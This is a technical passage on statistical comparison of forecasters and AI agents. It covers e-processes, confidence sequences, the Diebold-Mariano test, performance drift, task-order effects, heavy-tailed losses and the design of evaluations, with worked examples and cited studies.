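An e-value is a nonnegative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 under the null. An e-process is a sequence of e-values that keeps this property no matter when the evaluator stops. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of recent statistical reforms, also explains e-values through betting. A true null gives the bettor no advantage, so a large profit casts doubt on it.

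Suppose the bettor plans to quit on reaching 20 units. If the probability of ever reaching 20 were above 5%, the expected wealth on quitting would exceed 1, which the null rules out. The probability is therefore at most 5%, however long the run, a result known as Ville's inequality. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) points out that when the null and the alternative each specify a single distribution, multiplying likelihood ratios gives a wealth process of this kind. The resulting test is Abraham Wald's sequential test without its boundary for accepting the null.

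The argument doesn't require independent episodes. The bettor chooses each stake from past results. The null hypothesis limits the expected differential given those same results, so no pattern in them can make the next bet favourable.

An ordinary test does not control false rejections under repeated looks. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated 600 independent pairs of forecasts and allowed a t-test to stop early at 150, 300 or 450. The nominal 5% test rejected a true null 12% of the time. A DM test has the same problem even when its standard error is correct. However, *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) notes that if the evaluator plans only a few looks, a boundary designed for that schedule can have more power than an e-process.

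### From bets to an interval

Choe and Ramdas (2023), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, built a confidence sequence for the average expected differential given the past:

Δ_T = (1/T) × Σ E(d_t | everything before episode t)

Their "weak null" is that Δ_t is zero or negative at every t, which means A has never been behind on average. The multiplicative bets above don't test this null. If A has the advantage in the first 100 episodes and B has an equal advantage in the next 100, the average never favours B, so the null is true, but a bettor could still profit by betting only in the second half.

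Choe and Ramdas therefore keep λ fixed and start from the process

exp[λ × Σ (d_t − E(d_t | past)) − penalty]

The penalty offsets the random variation in d_t and keeps the process's expected value at or below 1. For differentials between −1 and 1, a penalty of λ²/2 per episode is enough. The conditional expectations are unknown, but they enter the process only through their sum. Under the weak null that sum is at most zero, so leaving it out cannot make the process larger, and the result is an e-process the evaluator can calculate.

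The same method can test any other value of Δ_T. After each episode, the values that the test does not reject form an interval, and the series of these intervals is called a confidence sequence. With 95% probability, every interval in the sequence contains the value of Δ_T at that point. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has 95% coverage only at one sample size fixed in advance.

The evaluator doesn't have to pick a single λ. Averaging the process over a normal distribution of λ gives a normal-mixture confidence sequence, with half-width

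(1/T) × √[(T + r) × ln((T + r) / (0.05² × r))]

where r determines the sample size at which the interval is tightest relative to its best possible width. The evaluator must choose r before seeing the data.

### Systems A and B

For the comparison of A and B, assume also that the differentials lie between −1 and 1. The best r for 200 episodes is about 24.4, which gives

- half-width = √[224.4 × ln(224.4 / 0.061)] / 200 = 42.9 / 200 = 0.215
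- 95% interval = −0.145 to 0.285

The interval is this wide because the formula uses only the range of the differentials and allows for a standard deviation as high as 1, when the actual one is 0.30. Choe and Ramdas's main method, an empirical Bernstein confidence sequence, adapts to the variance. It replaces T inside the square root with

V = Σ (d_t − average of the earlier differentials)²

and uses a slightly different boundary, which a computer has to solve for. For A and B, V is about 18 and the half-width about 0.10.

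V uses the average of earlier differentials to predict d_t, but any other prediction made before the episode is allowed. Predicting each differential with the autoregression instead reduces V to about 11.5 and the half-width to about 0.09. A poor prediction would widen the interval but not invalidate it.

Choe and Ramdas also describe an asymptotic confidence sequence, which doesn't need bounded losses but is only approximately valid, and only in long runs. The table compares these intervals with the one based on the correct long-run standard error.

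| Method | Quantity covered | Half-width | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct long-run standard error | long-run mean | 0.083 | −0.013 to 0.153 |
| Normal mixture | Δ_T | 0.215 | −0.145 to 0.285 |
| Empirical Bernstein | Δ_T | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.17 |
| Empirical Bernstein with autoregressive predictions | Δ_T | 0.09 | −0.02 to 0.16 |
| Asymptotic, Choe and Ramdas's default tuning | Δ_T | 0.073 | −0.003 to 0.143 |
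| Asymptotic, tuned to V = 18 | Δ_T | 0.064 | 0.006 to 0.134 |

The intervals in the last two rows differ only in their tuning, yet only one includes zero. An evaluator who tuned the interval after seeing V could choose the result, just as an evaluator could by choosing the Diebold-Mariano test's bandwidth after seeing the data.

If the observed mean stayed at 0.07 and each method were tuned for the length it needed, the empirical Bernstein interval would exclude zero after about 340 episodes and the normal mixture after about 1,900. Adapting to the variance therefore reduces the number of episodes needed far more than any adjustment of r.

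### Better over this stretch, or better in the long run

None of these confidence sequences estimates a long-run variance, because autocorrelation is part of their target and not an error to correct for. In the first-order autoregression for A and B, the expected differential given the past is 0.4 × μ + 0.6 × d_{t−1}, where μ is the long-run mean. Averaging over the run gives, apart from a negligible effect at the two ends,

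Δ_T ≈ 0.4 × μ + 0.6 × d̄

Suppose the two systems are equally good in the long run, so that μ is zero. With an observed mean of 0.07, Δ_T is still about 0.042, which means that B had the lower expected loss, given what had happened before each episode, on average over these 200 episodes. This advantage came from a run of favourable shocks whose effects fade within about ten episodes, so it is no reason to expect B to have the lower loss over the next 200.

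A valid rejection can therefore become a false claim when someone reports it as "B is better". In long runs, an empirical Bernstein interval tuned to the current sample size extends about three ordinary standard errors on either side of the mean. If μ is zero, the interval excludes zero at that sample size in about 13% of runs when the autocorrelation is 0.6, and in about 49% when it is 0.9, even though it covers Δ_T as often as it should. With only 200 episodes and an autocorrelation of 0.6, the interval is so wide that it excludes zero in only about 2% of runs.

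An evaluator can convert the interval for Δ_T into one for μ by solving the equation above, but this multiplies the half-width by 1/0.4. For A and B, the half-width grows from 0.10 to 0.25. The conversion also requires the autoregressive coefficient, so it brings back the assumption about dependence that the method avoided.

The earlier coin-toss example is the most extreme case of this difference. If B gets the faster server, a confidence sequence correctly converges to an advantage of 1 for that run, whereas the DM null concerns the average over both outcomes of the toss. For the same reason, a confidence sequence for bounded differentials remains valid near a unit root, where the DM test fails.

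Choe and Ramdas write that their methods support the claim that one forecaster has done better, but not the claim that it will do better. Extending the result to the future takes assumptions, which they leave to the user. The first claim is enough to award a prize in a forecasting competition, but someone choosing a system to deploy usually needs the second.

### Every episode, or on average

Henzi and Ziegel test the null hypothesis that, given the past, one forecaster is at least as good as the other on every occasion. Choe and Ramdas call this the "strong null", and it is a one-sided version of Giacomini and White's conditional null. It suits multiplicative bets, which Henzi and Ziegel worked out for yes-or-no outcomes such as rain.

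Suppose forecaster P gives a 30% chance of rain and forecaster Q gives 50%. The loss is the Brier score, the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none). If it rains, P's loss is 0.49 and Q's is 0.25, a difference of 0.24. If it stays dry, the losses are 0.09 and 0.25, a difference of −0.16. Henzi and Ziegel divide the difference by the size of the bettor's worst outcome, here 0.16, so the wealth changes by a factor of

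- 1 + 1.5 × λ if it rains
- 1 − λ if it stays dry

The bet is fair when the true chance of rain is 40%, halfway between the forecasts. If P is at least as good as Q, the chance is 40% or less, so the bettor cannot expect to gain.

Rejecting the strong null, that a forecaster is never better than its rival, is weak evidence that the forecaster is better overall. In an example from Choe and Ramdas, one forecaster is slightly better every seventh day and much worse on the other six. The strong null is false here, so a powerful test will reject it, even though this forecaster is worse overall.

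Autocorrelation has a similar effect. Suppose A and B are equally good in the long run, but their differentials have an autocorrelation of 0.6. Then whenever B does better in one episode, it has the lower expected loss in the next. A bettor who stakes half their money on B after each episode in which B did better, and nothing otherwise, will typically turn 1 unit into several hundred within 200 episodes. This gain is very strong evidence that the differentials are predictable, but not that B is better on average.

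Henzi and Ziegel acknowledge that their null hypothesis is strong. They recommend it for comparing a new method with an established one, where a minimal requirement is that the new method sometimes wins.

### Baseball and rain

Choe and Ramdas tested their method on 25,165 Major League Baseball games from 2010 to 2019, comparing the win probabilities published by FiveThirtyEight, a statistical news site, with those implied by betting odds. The final 95% interval put the average Brier loss of the betting odds 0.0006 to 0.0027 below FiveThirtyEight's. The e-value against the null that the odds were no better was 2,979, above the threshold of 40 for one side of a two-sided 5% test. But the interval consistently excluded zero only after about 10,000 games, roughly four seasons. The odds beat a constant forecast of 50% by more, between 0.007 and 0.011.

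Both papers also analysed forecasts of rain at four European airports. One comparison is between the full and reduced versions of HCLR, a statistical model that corrects the output of weather simulations. Only the full version uses how much the simulations disagree. The table shows results for one-day forecasts, where the null hypothesis is that the reduced version is at least as good as the full one. An e-value of 20 or more rejects a one-sided null at the 5% level.

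| Airport | DM test, one-sided p-value | E-value, strong null | E-value, weak null |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brussels | 0.07 | about 130 | 1.1 |
| Frankfurt | below 0.0001 | about 2,400 | above 100 |
| London | 0.37 | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| Zurich | 0.0003 | 62 | above 100 |

In Brussels, the evidence against the strong null was very strong, but the DM test did not reject and the weak-null e-value was close to 1. The average Brier scores differed by only 0.001. Henzi and Ziegel attribute the disagreement to the different null hypotheses. The full model probably predicted better on some days, and a bettor could profit from those days even though the average scores were almost equal. In the other three cities, all three methods agreed on whether to reject.

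Evidence that one method is better can also weaken as more data arrive. In another Brussels comparison, Choe and Ramdas found that one method was significantly better in 2012 and again from 2016, but not from late 2012 to late 2015. An evaluator who had stopped in 2012 would have reported a valid result about the period up to then.

### Delayed outcomes

The basic methods assume that each outcome is known before the next forecast. The earlier trading agent is scored every evening on its return over the next five days, so the bettor must place four more bets before the first is settled. Multiplying all the payoffs would no longer give an e-value, because several bets depend on the same unseen days.

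For outcomes that arrive h periods later, Henzi and Ziegel split the forecasts into h interleaved series. With five-day returns, the first series contains days 1, 6, 11 and so on. Within a series, each bet is settled before the next begins, so the wealth process is valid again, and the average of the five final wealths is an e-value. Each series has only a fifth of the data, so the method loses power. In Henzi and Ziegel's simulations, the gap in power between the DM test and the e-values widened as the delay grew.

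Stopping also becomes more complicated because up to h − 1 bets are still open when the evaluator stops, and their outcomes could reduce the wealth below the threshold. Henzi and Ziegel's rule therefore requires enough wealth to stay above the threshold even if the open bets turn out as badly as possible.

Delays make the weak null even harder to test. If the overall average is at or below zero, at least one of the h series must have an average at or below zero, but the others may not. Choe and Ramdas therefore have to use the smallest of the h wealths instead of their average. For two-day rain forecasts in Frankfurt, the smallest wealth gave an e-value of 1.5 when comparing the two HCLR versions. Averaging the wealths gave 70, but this tests the narrower null that neither series, taken alone, favours the full model. Choe and Ramdas describe a confidence sequence for delayed outcomes as an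 open problem.

One way to avoid the problem is to condition on everything known just before the outcome, not on what the forecasters knew. The basic method then applies, but the quantity it estimates changes again. For a five-day return, four of the five days have passed by then, so the "expected" differential includes most of the luck in those days.

### Unbounded losses and rare failures

Squared errors and money losses often have no upper limit, and without some limit on the tails, a single future episode could reverse any average. An evaluator can cap the loss, which changes what the comparison measures, or use the asymptotic version. Choe and Ramdas's e-process also allows a different bound for each episode, if the evaluator knows it before the episode begins. A trading agent's position limits might provide such a bound if the agent cannot lose more than it has invested.

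A loss differential can have a known range even when the outcome does not. Coelho (2026), in *Comparing tail forecasts*, shows this for prediction intervals. The usual loss for a 95% interval is its width plus 40 times the distance by which the outcome misses it. If A predicts −2 to 2 and B predicts −3 to 3, A's loss is lower by 2 whenever the outcome falls inside both intervals. If the outcome is 10, A's loss is 324 and B's is 286. The differential is 38, the largest possible for any outcome. Coelho uses these known ranges to build a confidence sequence that needs no assumption about the distribution of outcomes.

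Coelho also found that the DM test can fail for a reason unrelated to autocorrelation. When two interval forecasts are compared, the narrower one scores better by a nearly constant amount until an outcome falls outside one of the intervals, so the DM statistic becomes very large. The test can then favour the narrower forecast even if its rare misses make it worse on average. He compared risk forecasts for seven stock indices in 250-day windows. Of the significant DM results that favoured the less cautious model, 18.4% contradicted the ranking on the remaining days, compared with 6.9% of those that favoured the more cautious one.

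A DM test can favour the worse agent when failures are rare. Suppose A's loss is about 0.005 lower than B's on most episodes, but A has a 1% chance per episode of a failure that adds 1 to its loss. B is better on average, yet A never fails in 13% of 200-episode runs, and a DM test on those runs would strongly favour A. A confidence sequence that allows for loss differentials up to 1 would still include zero in those runs, because it accounts for losses that are possible but have not yet occurred.

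### Stopping AI evaluations early

Evaluators often stop expensive AI tests early. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), a framework for checking whether AI models that read images understand stock-price charts, cites budget limits and providers withdrawing a model as reasons. Its tests use e-processes, so they remain valid after such interruptions. However, the framework bets on the average score from each episode rather than on every answer in a dependent sequence, and it treats these averages as independent.

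This design also removes the ambiguity about the target. If episodes are independent and have the same expected differential, past results do not change the next one's expected differential, so Δ_T equals the long-run mean and a rejection supports a claim about both. Evaluators who can reset a system between episodes, or run several independent streams, can therefore stop early and still draw a conclusion about lasting performance. Evaluators with a single dependent stream can also stop early, but their conclusion covers only the episodes they ran.

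On a fixed benchmark, the question may instead be which agent would win if both completed every task. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed completed results from public benchmarks to find how many tasks would have been enough. A partial run was enough if it covered all the main groups of tasks, reached the wrong conclusion in at most 5% of cases and left at most a quarter of comparisons undecided. This took 15% of the tasks for AppWorld, which tests agents that operate apps, but 90% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs. For SWE-bench Lite, another set of repairs, even 95% was not enough. Huang notes that these results describe only the completed benchmarks, and that claims about future tasks or formal rules for stopping a live evaluation would need a different model.

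## When the average difference is unstable or poorly defined

Corrections for autocorrelation improve the standard error of the mean differential, but they do not help when the mean itself depends on the run length, the task order or the systems' training data, or when a few very large losses dominate it. Most of these problems can arise even if consecutive differentials are uncorrelated.

### Performance that drifts

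A learning agent's expected loss changes from episode to episode, so its average loss depends on where the evaluator starts and stops counting. In *Memory as a Controlled Process*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested MemCon, a controller that learns when an agent should consult its memory and when to merge or delete old entries. They ran versions with and without this maintenance on a stream of 400 tasks. The table gives their success rates, with the running gap between them added.

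| Tasks | Without maintenance | With maintenance | Gap in this block | Gap since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 47% | 46% | −1 | −1 |
| 101–200 | 55% | 56% | +1 | 0 |
| 201–300 | 57% | 61% | +4 | +1.3 |
| 301–400 | 56% | 64% | +8 | +3 |

An evaluator who stopped after 100 tasks would slightly prefer the version without maintenance, and one who stopped after 200 would call it a tie. Someone about to deploy the agent for thousands of tasks would care most about the last block. The trend is uncertain, however, because this is a single stream and, if the two versions succeed or fail independently, the gap in each block has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

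Jiang and colleagues also started the controller with deliberately wrong preferences and ran it on ALFWorld, a set of 134 simulated household tasks. In the first 30 tasks, it succeeded 26.7% of the time, compared with 43.3% for the same memory without a controller. In the remaining 104 tasks, it succeeded 71.2% of the time, compared with 64.4%. The controller's overall lead of 1.5 points averages an early deficit and a later advantage, and the lead would have grown if the stream had been longer.

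The relative performance of frozen systems can also change if their surroundings change. *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities* (Rossi, 2022) points out that breaks in a model's parameters are neither necessary nor sufficient for its forecasting performance to vary over time.

Drift also distorts the DM test. Write d_t = μ_t + e_t, where μ_t is the expected differential at episode t and e_t is the random part. If μ_t changes slowly, every sample autocovariance at a short lag includes roughly the variance of μ_t over the run, called v here. The Newey-West weights add up to M, so the estimated long-run variance is about

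σ² + M × v

where σ² is the long-run variance of e_t. Since M grows with the sample, so does the estimate. This explains the near-zero size mentioned earlier, which Harvey, Leybourne and Zu, in *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments*, proved for large samples. The test's power can suffer too.

Suppose A is better by 0.1 in the first 100 episodes and B is better by 0.1 in the last 100, and the random part behaves as in the running example. With M = 19, the switch adds about 0.17 to a variance estimate that would otherwise average 0.29, and the test's size falls from 6% to about 2%. Not rejecting is correct because the average difference over the run is zero, but an evaluator who looks only at the test result will miss that B is now ahead.

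### The fluctuation test

Giacomini and Rossi (2010), in *Forecast comparisons in unstable environments*, proposed examining the whole path of relative performance, which may contain information that an average loses. Their fluctuation test computes a DM statistic in a moving window:

- choose a window of m consecutive episodes
- compute the mean differential in every such window
- multiply each mean by √m / σ̂, where σ̂ is the estimated long-run standard deviation
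- reject if the largest result, ignoring its sign, exceeds a critical value that depends on m/T

The 5% critical value is about 2.78 if the window covers half the run and about 3.39 if it covers a tenth. Both exceed 1.96 because the test uses the most extreme statistic from many overlapping windows.

The null hypothesis is that the expected differential is zero at every episode. Either a constant or a changing advantage can therefore cause a rejection, and the evaluator has to look at the plotted path to tell which it was. Giacomini and Rossi also proposed a one-time reversal test for cases where the two forecasters swap ranks once.

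Shorter windows give less precise means. For A and B, the mean difference over 100 episodes has a standard error of 0.06, so it has to reach 0.167 to be significant, twice the threshold for the whole run. A switch in the mean difference from −0.1 to +0.1 halfway through the run would be significant only about 30% of the time.

The test also needs a long-run variance, which drift makes hard to estimate. Krueger's *Fluctuation Test* documents an R function that, by default, estimates the variance from the full sample and uses zero autocovariances. When the autocorrelation is 0.6, omitting the autocovariances halves the standard error, and the first and last windows alone would then produce a false finding about 30% of the time. With a longer bandwidth, drift inflates the variance estimate. At M = 19, a switch between −a and +a adds about 17 × a² to the estimate, so as a grows, the statistic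 levels off near 10/√17 = 2.4. Even a very large switch would therefore go undetected, because the critical value is 2.78.

Martins and Perron (2015), in *Improved Tests for Forecast Comparisons in the Presence of Instabilities*, recommend standard tests for structural change in the mean of the loss differentials. One of these, the sup-Wald test, compares the means before and after every possible break and uses the largest difference. An evaluator can estimate the variance from deviations around each segment's mean, which keeps the shift out of the standard error. These tests detect only changes in the mean, so a constant advantage for B does not trigger them.

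For agents with memory, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is One Score Enough?*, suggest simpler descriptive measures based on accuracy since the start of the stream. One is the drop from the highest value of this accuracy to its final value. Because this measure includes the first task, an agent that gets that task right has a peak of 100%, and its drop equals its final error rate. Excluding the first few dozen tasks would make the measure more informative.

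### One stream is one draw of task order

When an agent learns from its tasks, the mean differential also depends on task order. Yang and colleagues ran agents through the same tasks in two orders on LifelongAgentBench, an earlier benchmark for learning agents, and found that the agents' ranking changed. Two orders are too few to show how often this happens, and part of the change may come from randomness in the language model's answers.

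A DM test on one stream cannot measure the uncertainty that arises when early tasks have lasting effects. Even a perfect estimate of the long-run variance describes only how much the mean would vary if the same kind of fluctuation continued. It does not show how the agents would have performed if an unhelpful task had come first and left a lasting note in memory.

Jiang and colleagues estimated the size of the effect on ALFWorld by varying the task order and the language model's random sampling across five seeds. They attribute 1.8 percentage points of variability to task order and 1.1 to sampling, but do not define the measure of variability. All three figures are probably standard deviations if the ± value they give for MemCon's success rate is included, because that value is 2.1, which equals √(1.8² + 1.1²). Task order would then account for 73% of the variance.

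Rerunning an agent on a single task order therefore makes its estimated performance look more precise than it is. With these figures, five reruns of one order would suggest a standard error of 1.1/√5 = 0.5 points. The actual standard error for performance averaged over all orders would be 1.9 points, because every rerun shares the same order effect. Using five different orders instead would reduce it to 0.9 points.

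The estimates deserve some caution, partly because five seeds give only a rough measure of variability. All twelve of the five-seed averages that Jiang and colleagues report also equal, to the decimal, the scores from single runs in their main comparison. This would be very unlikely if they had averaged five new runs, so they may have attached the new ± values to the old scores.

### Repeating the stream

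The remedy is the t-test on independent clusters described earlier, with each whole stream as one cluster:

- draw K random orders of the tasks
- before each stream, restore both systems to their starting state, including their memories
- run both systems through the tasks in the same order, with fresh random seeds
- run the t-test on the K mean differentials, with K − 1 degrees of freedom

Dependence within a stream is then not a problem. Blocks cut from a single stream don't offer this protection because they share the same early history. Giving both systems the same order preserves the benefit of pairing.

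The main drawback of repeating streams is that it requires more episodes. Suppose that task order shifts the mean differential between A and B by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.05. Within a stream of 200 episodes, the standard error is 0.0424 as before, so stream means have a standard deviation of √(0.05² + 0.0424²) = 0.066. A DM test on one stream, even with the correct long-run variance, would then reject a true null about 21% of the time. The table shows the results of using repeated streams if the true difference is 0.07.

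| Streams K | Total episodes per system | Critical value | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 12.71 | 10% |
| 3 | 600 | 4.30 | 19% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 2.78 | 44% |
| 10 | 2,000 | 2.26 | 85% |

Some of the loss in power comes from estimating the variance with so few observations. If task order had no effect, five streams of 200 episodes would have a power of 79%, while a DM test with the correct standard error on one stream of 1,000 would have 96%. With five streams, however, the evaluator does not have to assume that order is harmless.

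Splitting the original 200 episodes into five streams of 40 would provide separate streams without running more episodes, but it would measure only how the agents perform over their first 40 episodes. An agent that needs 100 episodes to build a useful memory would never show its advantage.

With few streams, the choice of test also matters. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, Jiang and colleagues report that MemCon leads the best alternative by 4.0 points, with a bootstrap p-value of 0.011 from five seeds. If the ± values are standard deviations and the two systems' scores vary independently, a t-test gives t = 2.28 and a p-value of 0.08. A positive correlation between the scores would strengthen the result, and a correlation of about 0.34 would make it significant. The 8.2-point lead on ALFWorld is significant even without any correlation (t = 5.2).

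Repeated runs of the same task order count as one stream. Yang and colleagues built 50 task sequences for each type of history in PATH-Bench and ran every sequence five times. A test of average performance over histories of one type should first average the five runs of each sequence, which leaves 50 observations rather than 250. If all K streams contain the same tasks, the t-test's result generalizes to other orders of those tasks but not to other tasks.

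### Frozen systems and training methods

A system's training data can have the same lasting influence as an agent's early tasks. Giacomini and White, and also Diebold, claimed that the test statistic is normal in large samples. McCracken (2020), in *Diverging Tests of Equal Predictive Ability*, gave a counterexample in which the null hypothesis is true but the statistic diverges with probability 1. Coroneo and Iacone explain that when a forecaster estimates its parameters from a fixed, finite set of data, the loss differentials can depend on the first observations forever.

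Suppose, for example, that every outcome equals a constant θ plus independent noise with variance 1. Forecaster A always predicts the average of 25 initial observations, and forecaster B always predicts θ + 0.2. A's estimation error has variance 1/25 = 0.04, and B's squared bias is also 0.04, so the two have the same expected squared error when averaged over all possible initial samples.

Once the initial sample exists, A's error is a fixed number z, and the mean differential converges to

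z² − 0.04

A wins in the long run if z lies between −0.2 and 0.2, which happens for 68% of initial samples, and B wins for the other 32%. The limit of the average differential is almost never zero, so DM grows in magnitude in proportion to √T. If z is zero, DM is typically about −2 after 400 forecasts and −10 after 10,000. Yet the differentials are independent given the initial sample, so a plot of their autocorrelations would not reveal the problem.

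McCracken's result is about forecasting, and applying it to AI systems is an inference. Dependence on the initial data is not a problem for two frozen systems, because the evaluator wants to know which of these two has the lower loss, and z² − 0.04 measures that. The DM test is valid for this quantity as long as the differentials are weakly dependent once the systems are fixed.

To compare two training methods, the evaluator wants the average over z, but one trained system per method provides only one draw. As with the electricity forecasts, the evaluator needs more training runs, not more test episodes. Each run should use new data or new random seeds, depending on which source of variation the claim should cover. With ten independent pairs of trained systems, the evaluator has ten mean differentials and can use a t-test with nine degrees of freedom, as with ten streams.

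An agent with persistent memory can fall between these cases. If the agent never revises the notes from its first tasks, those tasks act like the initial sample, and a longer stream will not average out their effect.

### Losses with very heavy tails

Even when a process is stable, its average can be unreliable if extreme losses are common enough. The probability of a loss larger than x falls roughly in proportion to x^(−κ), where κ is the tail index. If κ is below 2, the variance is infinite and the usual central limit theorem fails. If κ is below 1, the expected loss doesn't exist either, so the null hypothesis of equal expected loss has no meaning.

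The choice of loss affects κ because squaring an error halves its tail index. Frederiksen, Matsui and Pedersen (2026), in *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing*, describe how this could matter for volatility forecasts. By one well-known estimate, stock returns have a tail index of about 3. Volatility measured by summing squared returns would then have an index of 1.5, and the squared error of a volatility forecast would have an index of 0.75. Using the absolute error would keep the index at 1.5, so the expected loss would at least exist.

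Frederiksen and colleagues simulated a DM test of a true null with a Newey-West standard error and a critical value of 1.96. They also simulated a remedy based on subsampling. In the table's skewed cases, 90% of extreme values had the same sign.

| Distribution | κ | DM, T = 1,000 | DM, T = 100,000 | Subsampling, T = 1,000 | Subsampling, T = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed | 1.1 | 71.2% | 70.6% | 50.4% | 15.1% |
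| Skewed | 1.3 | 35.2% | 33.0% | 15.3% | 6.0% |
| Skewed | 1.5 | 18.0% | 16.3% | 8.3% | 4.9% |
| Skewed | 1.9 | 8.0% | 6.0% | 4.6% | 4.0% |
| Symmetric | 1.1 | 4.9% | 3.0% | 7.3% | 5.2% |
| Symmetric | 1.9 | 7.6% | 5.5% | 4.5% | 3.7% |

The paper's headline figure of 70% thus requires both extremely heavy tails and strong skewness. With symmetric tails, the DM test's rejection rate stays close to 5%. Skewness matters because a typical run contains none of the largest possible losses, so its mean is too low and its standard error too small. Autocorrelation is not the cause, since results were similar for autoregressive coefficients from 0.1 to 0.9 (the table uses 0.5).

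The subsampling test obtains its critical values from shorter stretches of the same data:

- compute the sum of the differentials divided by the square root of the sum of their squares
- choose a block length of 1.5 × √T, rounded down
- compute the same ratio for every block of that length
- reject if the ratio for the whole run lies outside the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the block ratios

This requires neither a long-run variance nor an estimate of κ. The blocks for A and B have 21 episodes. The ratio for the whole run is 3.2 and the upper critical value would typically be about 3.5, so the test does not reject. As the table shows, the method reduces false findings in the worst case but is far from eliminating them, even with 1,000 observations.

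Frederiksen and colleagues applied both tests to ten methods of forecasting the risk of large moves in the Korean won's exchange rate with the dollar, across 6,333 trading days. Under the standard DM test, one sophisticated model was significantly better than all nine competitors. Under the subsampling test, the simple methods, which use a rolling window of past returns, were not significantly worse than any of the sophisticated ones.

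Infinite variance is a realistic concern for money losses and squared errors. It cannot occur with bounded losses, such as a loss of 0 or 1, but bounded losses can still cause problems if failures are rare.

### Too few failures to compare

Coelho also measured how often the DM test wrongly favours the narrower of two prediction intervals, the failure described earlier. In the simulations, outcomes were independent and both intervals had the same expected loss, so a two-sided 5% test should favour each interval in 2.5% of samples. With 99% intervals and 250 forecasts, the DM test favoured the narrower one in 12.0% of samples when outcomes were normally distributed and in 18.6% when they had heavier tails. It favoured the wider one in at most 2.8% of samples.

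The size of the distortion depended mainly on the expected number of misses (outcomes outside the narrower interval). Whenever this number was below 25, the test favoured the narrower interval more than 5% of the time. For rare failures, the effective sample size is therefore closer to the number of failures than to the number of episodes. In the earlier example, an agent with a 1% chance of a serious failure would average two failures in 200 episodes and 25 failures in 2,500. The threshold comes from particular simulations of intervals and is only a rough guide for other losses.

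The usual small-sample corrections don't help because they adjust the variance estimate, while the problem is skewness. Coelho found that the Harvey-Leybourne-Newbold correction and the fixed-smoothing periodogram test changed the error rates by at most 1.5 percentage points. A bootstrap that recomputes the t-statistic in every resample did much better. It favoured the narrower interval in at most 3.6% of samples, except in the hardest case (four expected misses), where the rate was 6.4%.

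A bootstrap can't help if the run contains no failures, since there are none to resample. An evaluator can still put an upper limit on the failure rate, which is about 1.5% at 95% confidence after 200 independent episodes without a failure. If each failure adds 1 to the loss, failures could raise the expected loss by as much as about 0.015 per episode, three times the 0.005 advantage in the earlier example. The evaluator could run more episodes or include more of the situations that cause failures, weighting the results by how often those situations occur in practice.

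### Designing the evaluation around the question

Many of these problems are easier to prevent than to correct. The first step is to define the estimand, the exact quantity the evaluation should estimate, before any results are available. For agents that learn, this means specifying where a stream starts, how long it lasts, how tasks are ordered and what the agent may remember. Otherwise, an evaluator could choose any of the running gaps in this section's first table (−1, 0, +1.3 or +3) and justify the choice afterwards.

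The estimand determines what to reset and which unit to use in the significance test:

| Question | What to reset, and when | Unit for the test |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent is better without experience? | everything, before every episode | episode |
| Which agent is better over its first 200 tasks? | everything, before every stream | stream |
| Which agent is better after 200 tasks of experience? | the agent to a copy of its saved memory, before every test task | task order that produced the saved memories |
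| Which training method produces the better system? | everything, before every episode | pair of training runs |

Resetting before every episode is the simplest way to remove dependence, but it can also remove the ability being tested. In Jiang and colleagues' main comparison on ALFWorld, MemCon succeeded on 67.9% of tasks, compared with 43.3% for the same agent without memory. If the evaluator had cleared the memory after every task, MemCon would have had nothing to retrieve, and most of this gap should have disappeared. The evaluator should reset files, databases and the rest of the environment between tasks, but clear the memory only between streams.

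To measure performance after 200 tasks, the evaluator can save each agent's memory at that point and test it on new tasks without further updates. Dong and colleagues use held-out tasks in this way, partly because strong performance during a stream may reflect task order or short-term adaptation. The test episodes can be independent given the saved memories, but a claim about the agents in general still requires saved memories from several task orders.

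The result can also depend on when the evaluator saves the memory. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Past Is Prologue*, tested successive versions of two agents' memories on difficult science questions and found that accuracy rose and fell instead of improving steadily. Adding a controller that could reject an update and keep the previous memory raised one agent's final accuracy on those questions from 73.4% to 81.5%. An evaluator who tests only the last saved memory may therefore be testing an agent just after a harmful update. Testing at several points chosen in advance is fairer, as long as the evaluator averages the results within each stream and does not count them as separate observations.

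Randomising the task order prevents a particular sequence, such as one with all the easy tasks first, from favouring one agent. It does not make a learning agent's episodes independent, and it can change what the comparison measures. If an agent will serve one customer for months, its tasks will build on each other, and a shuffled stream may understate the value of remembering them. In that case, each repeated stream should follow a different customer's history in its original order. Yang and colleagues add that neither fixed nor purely random orders show how past experience affects later performance, so they construct some histories that should help and others that should interfere.
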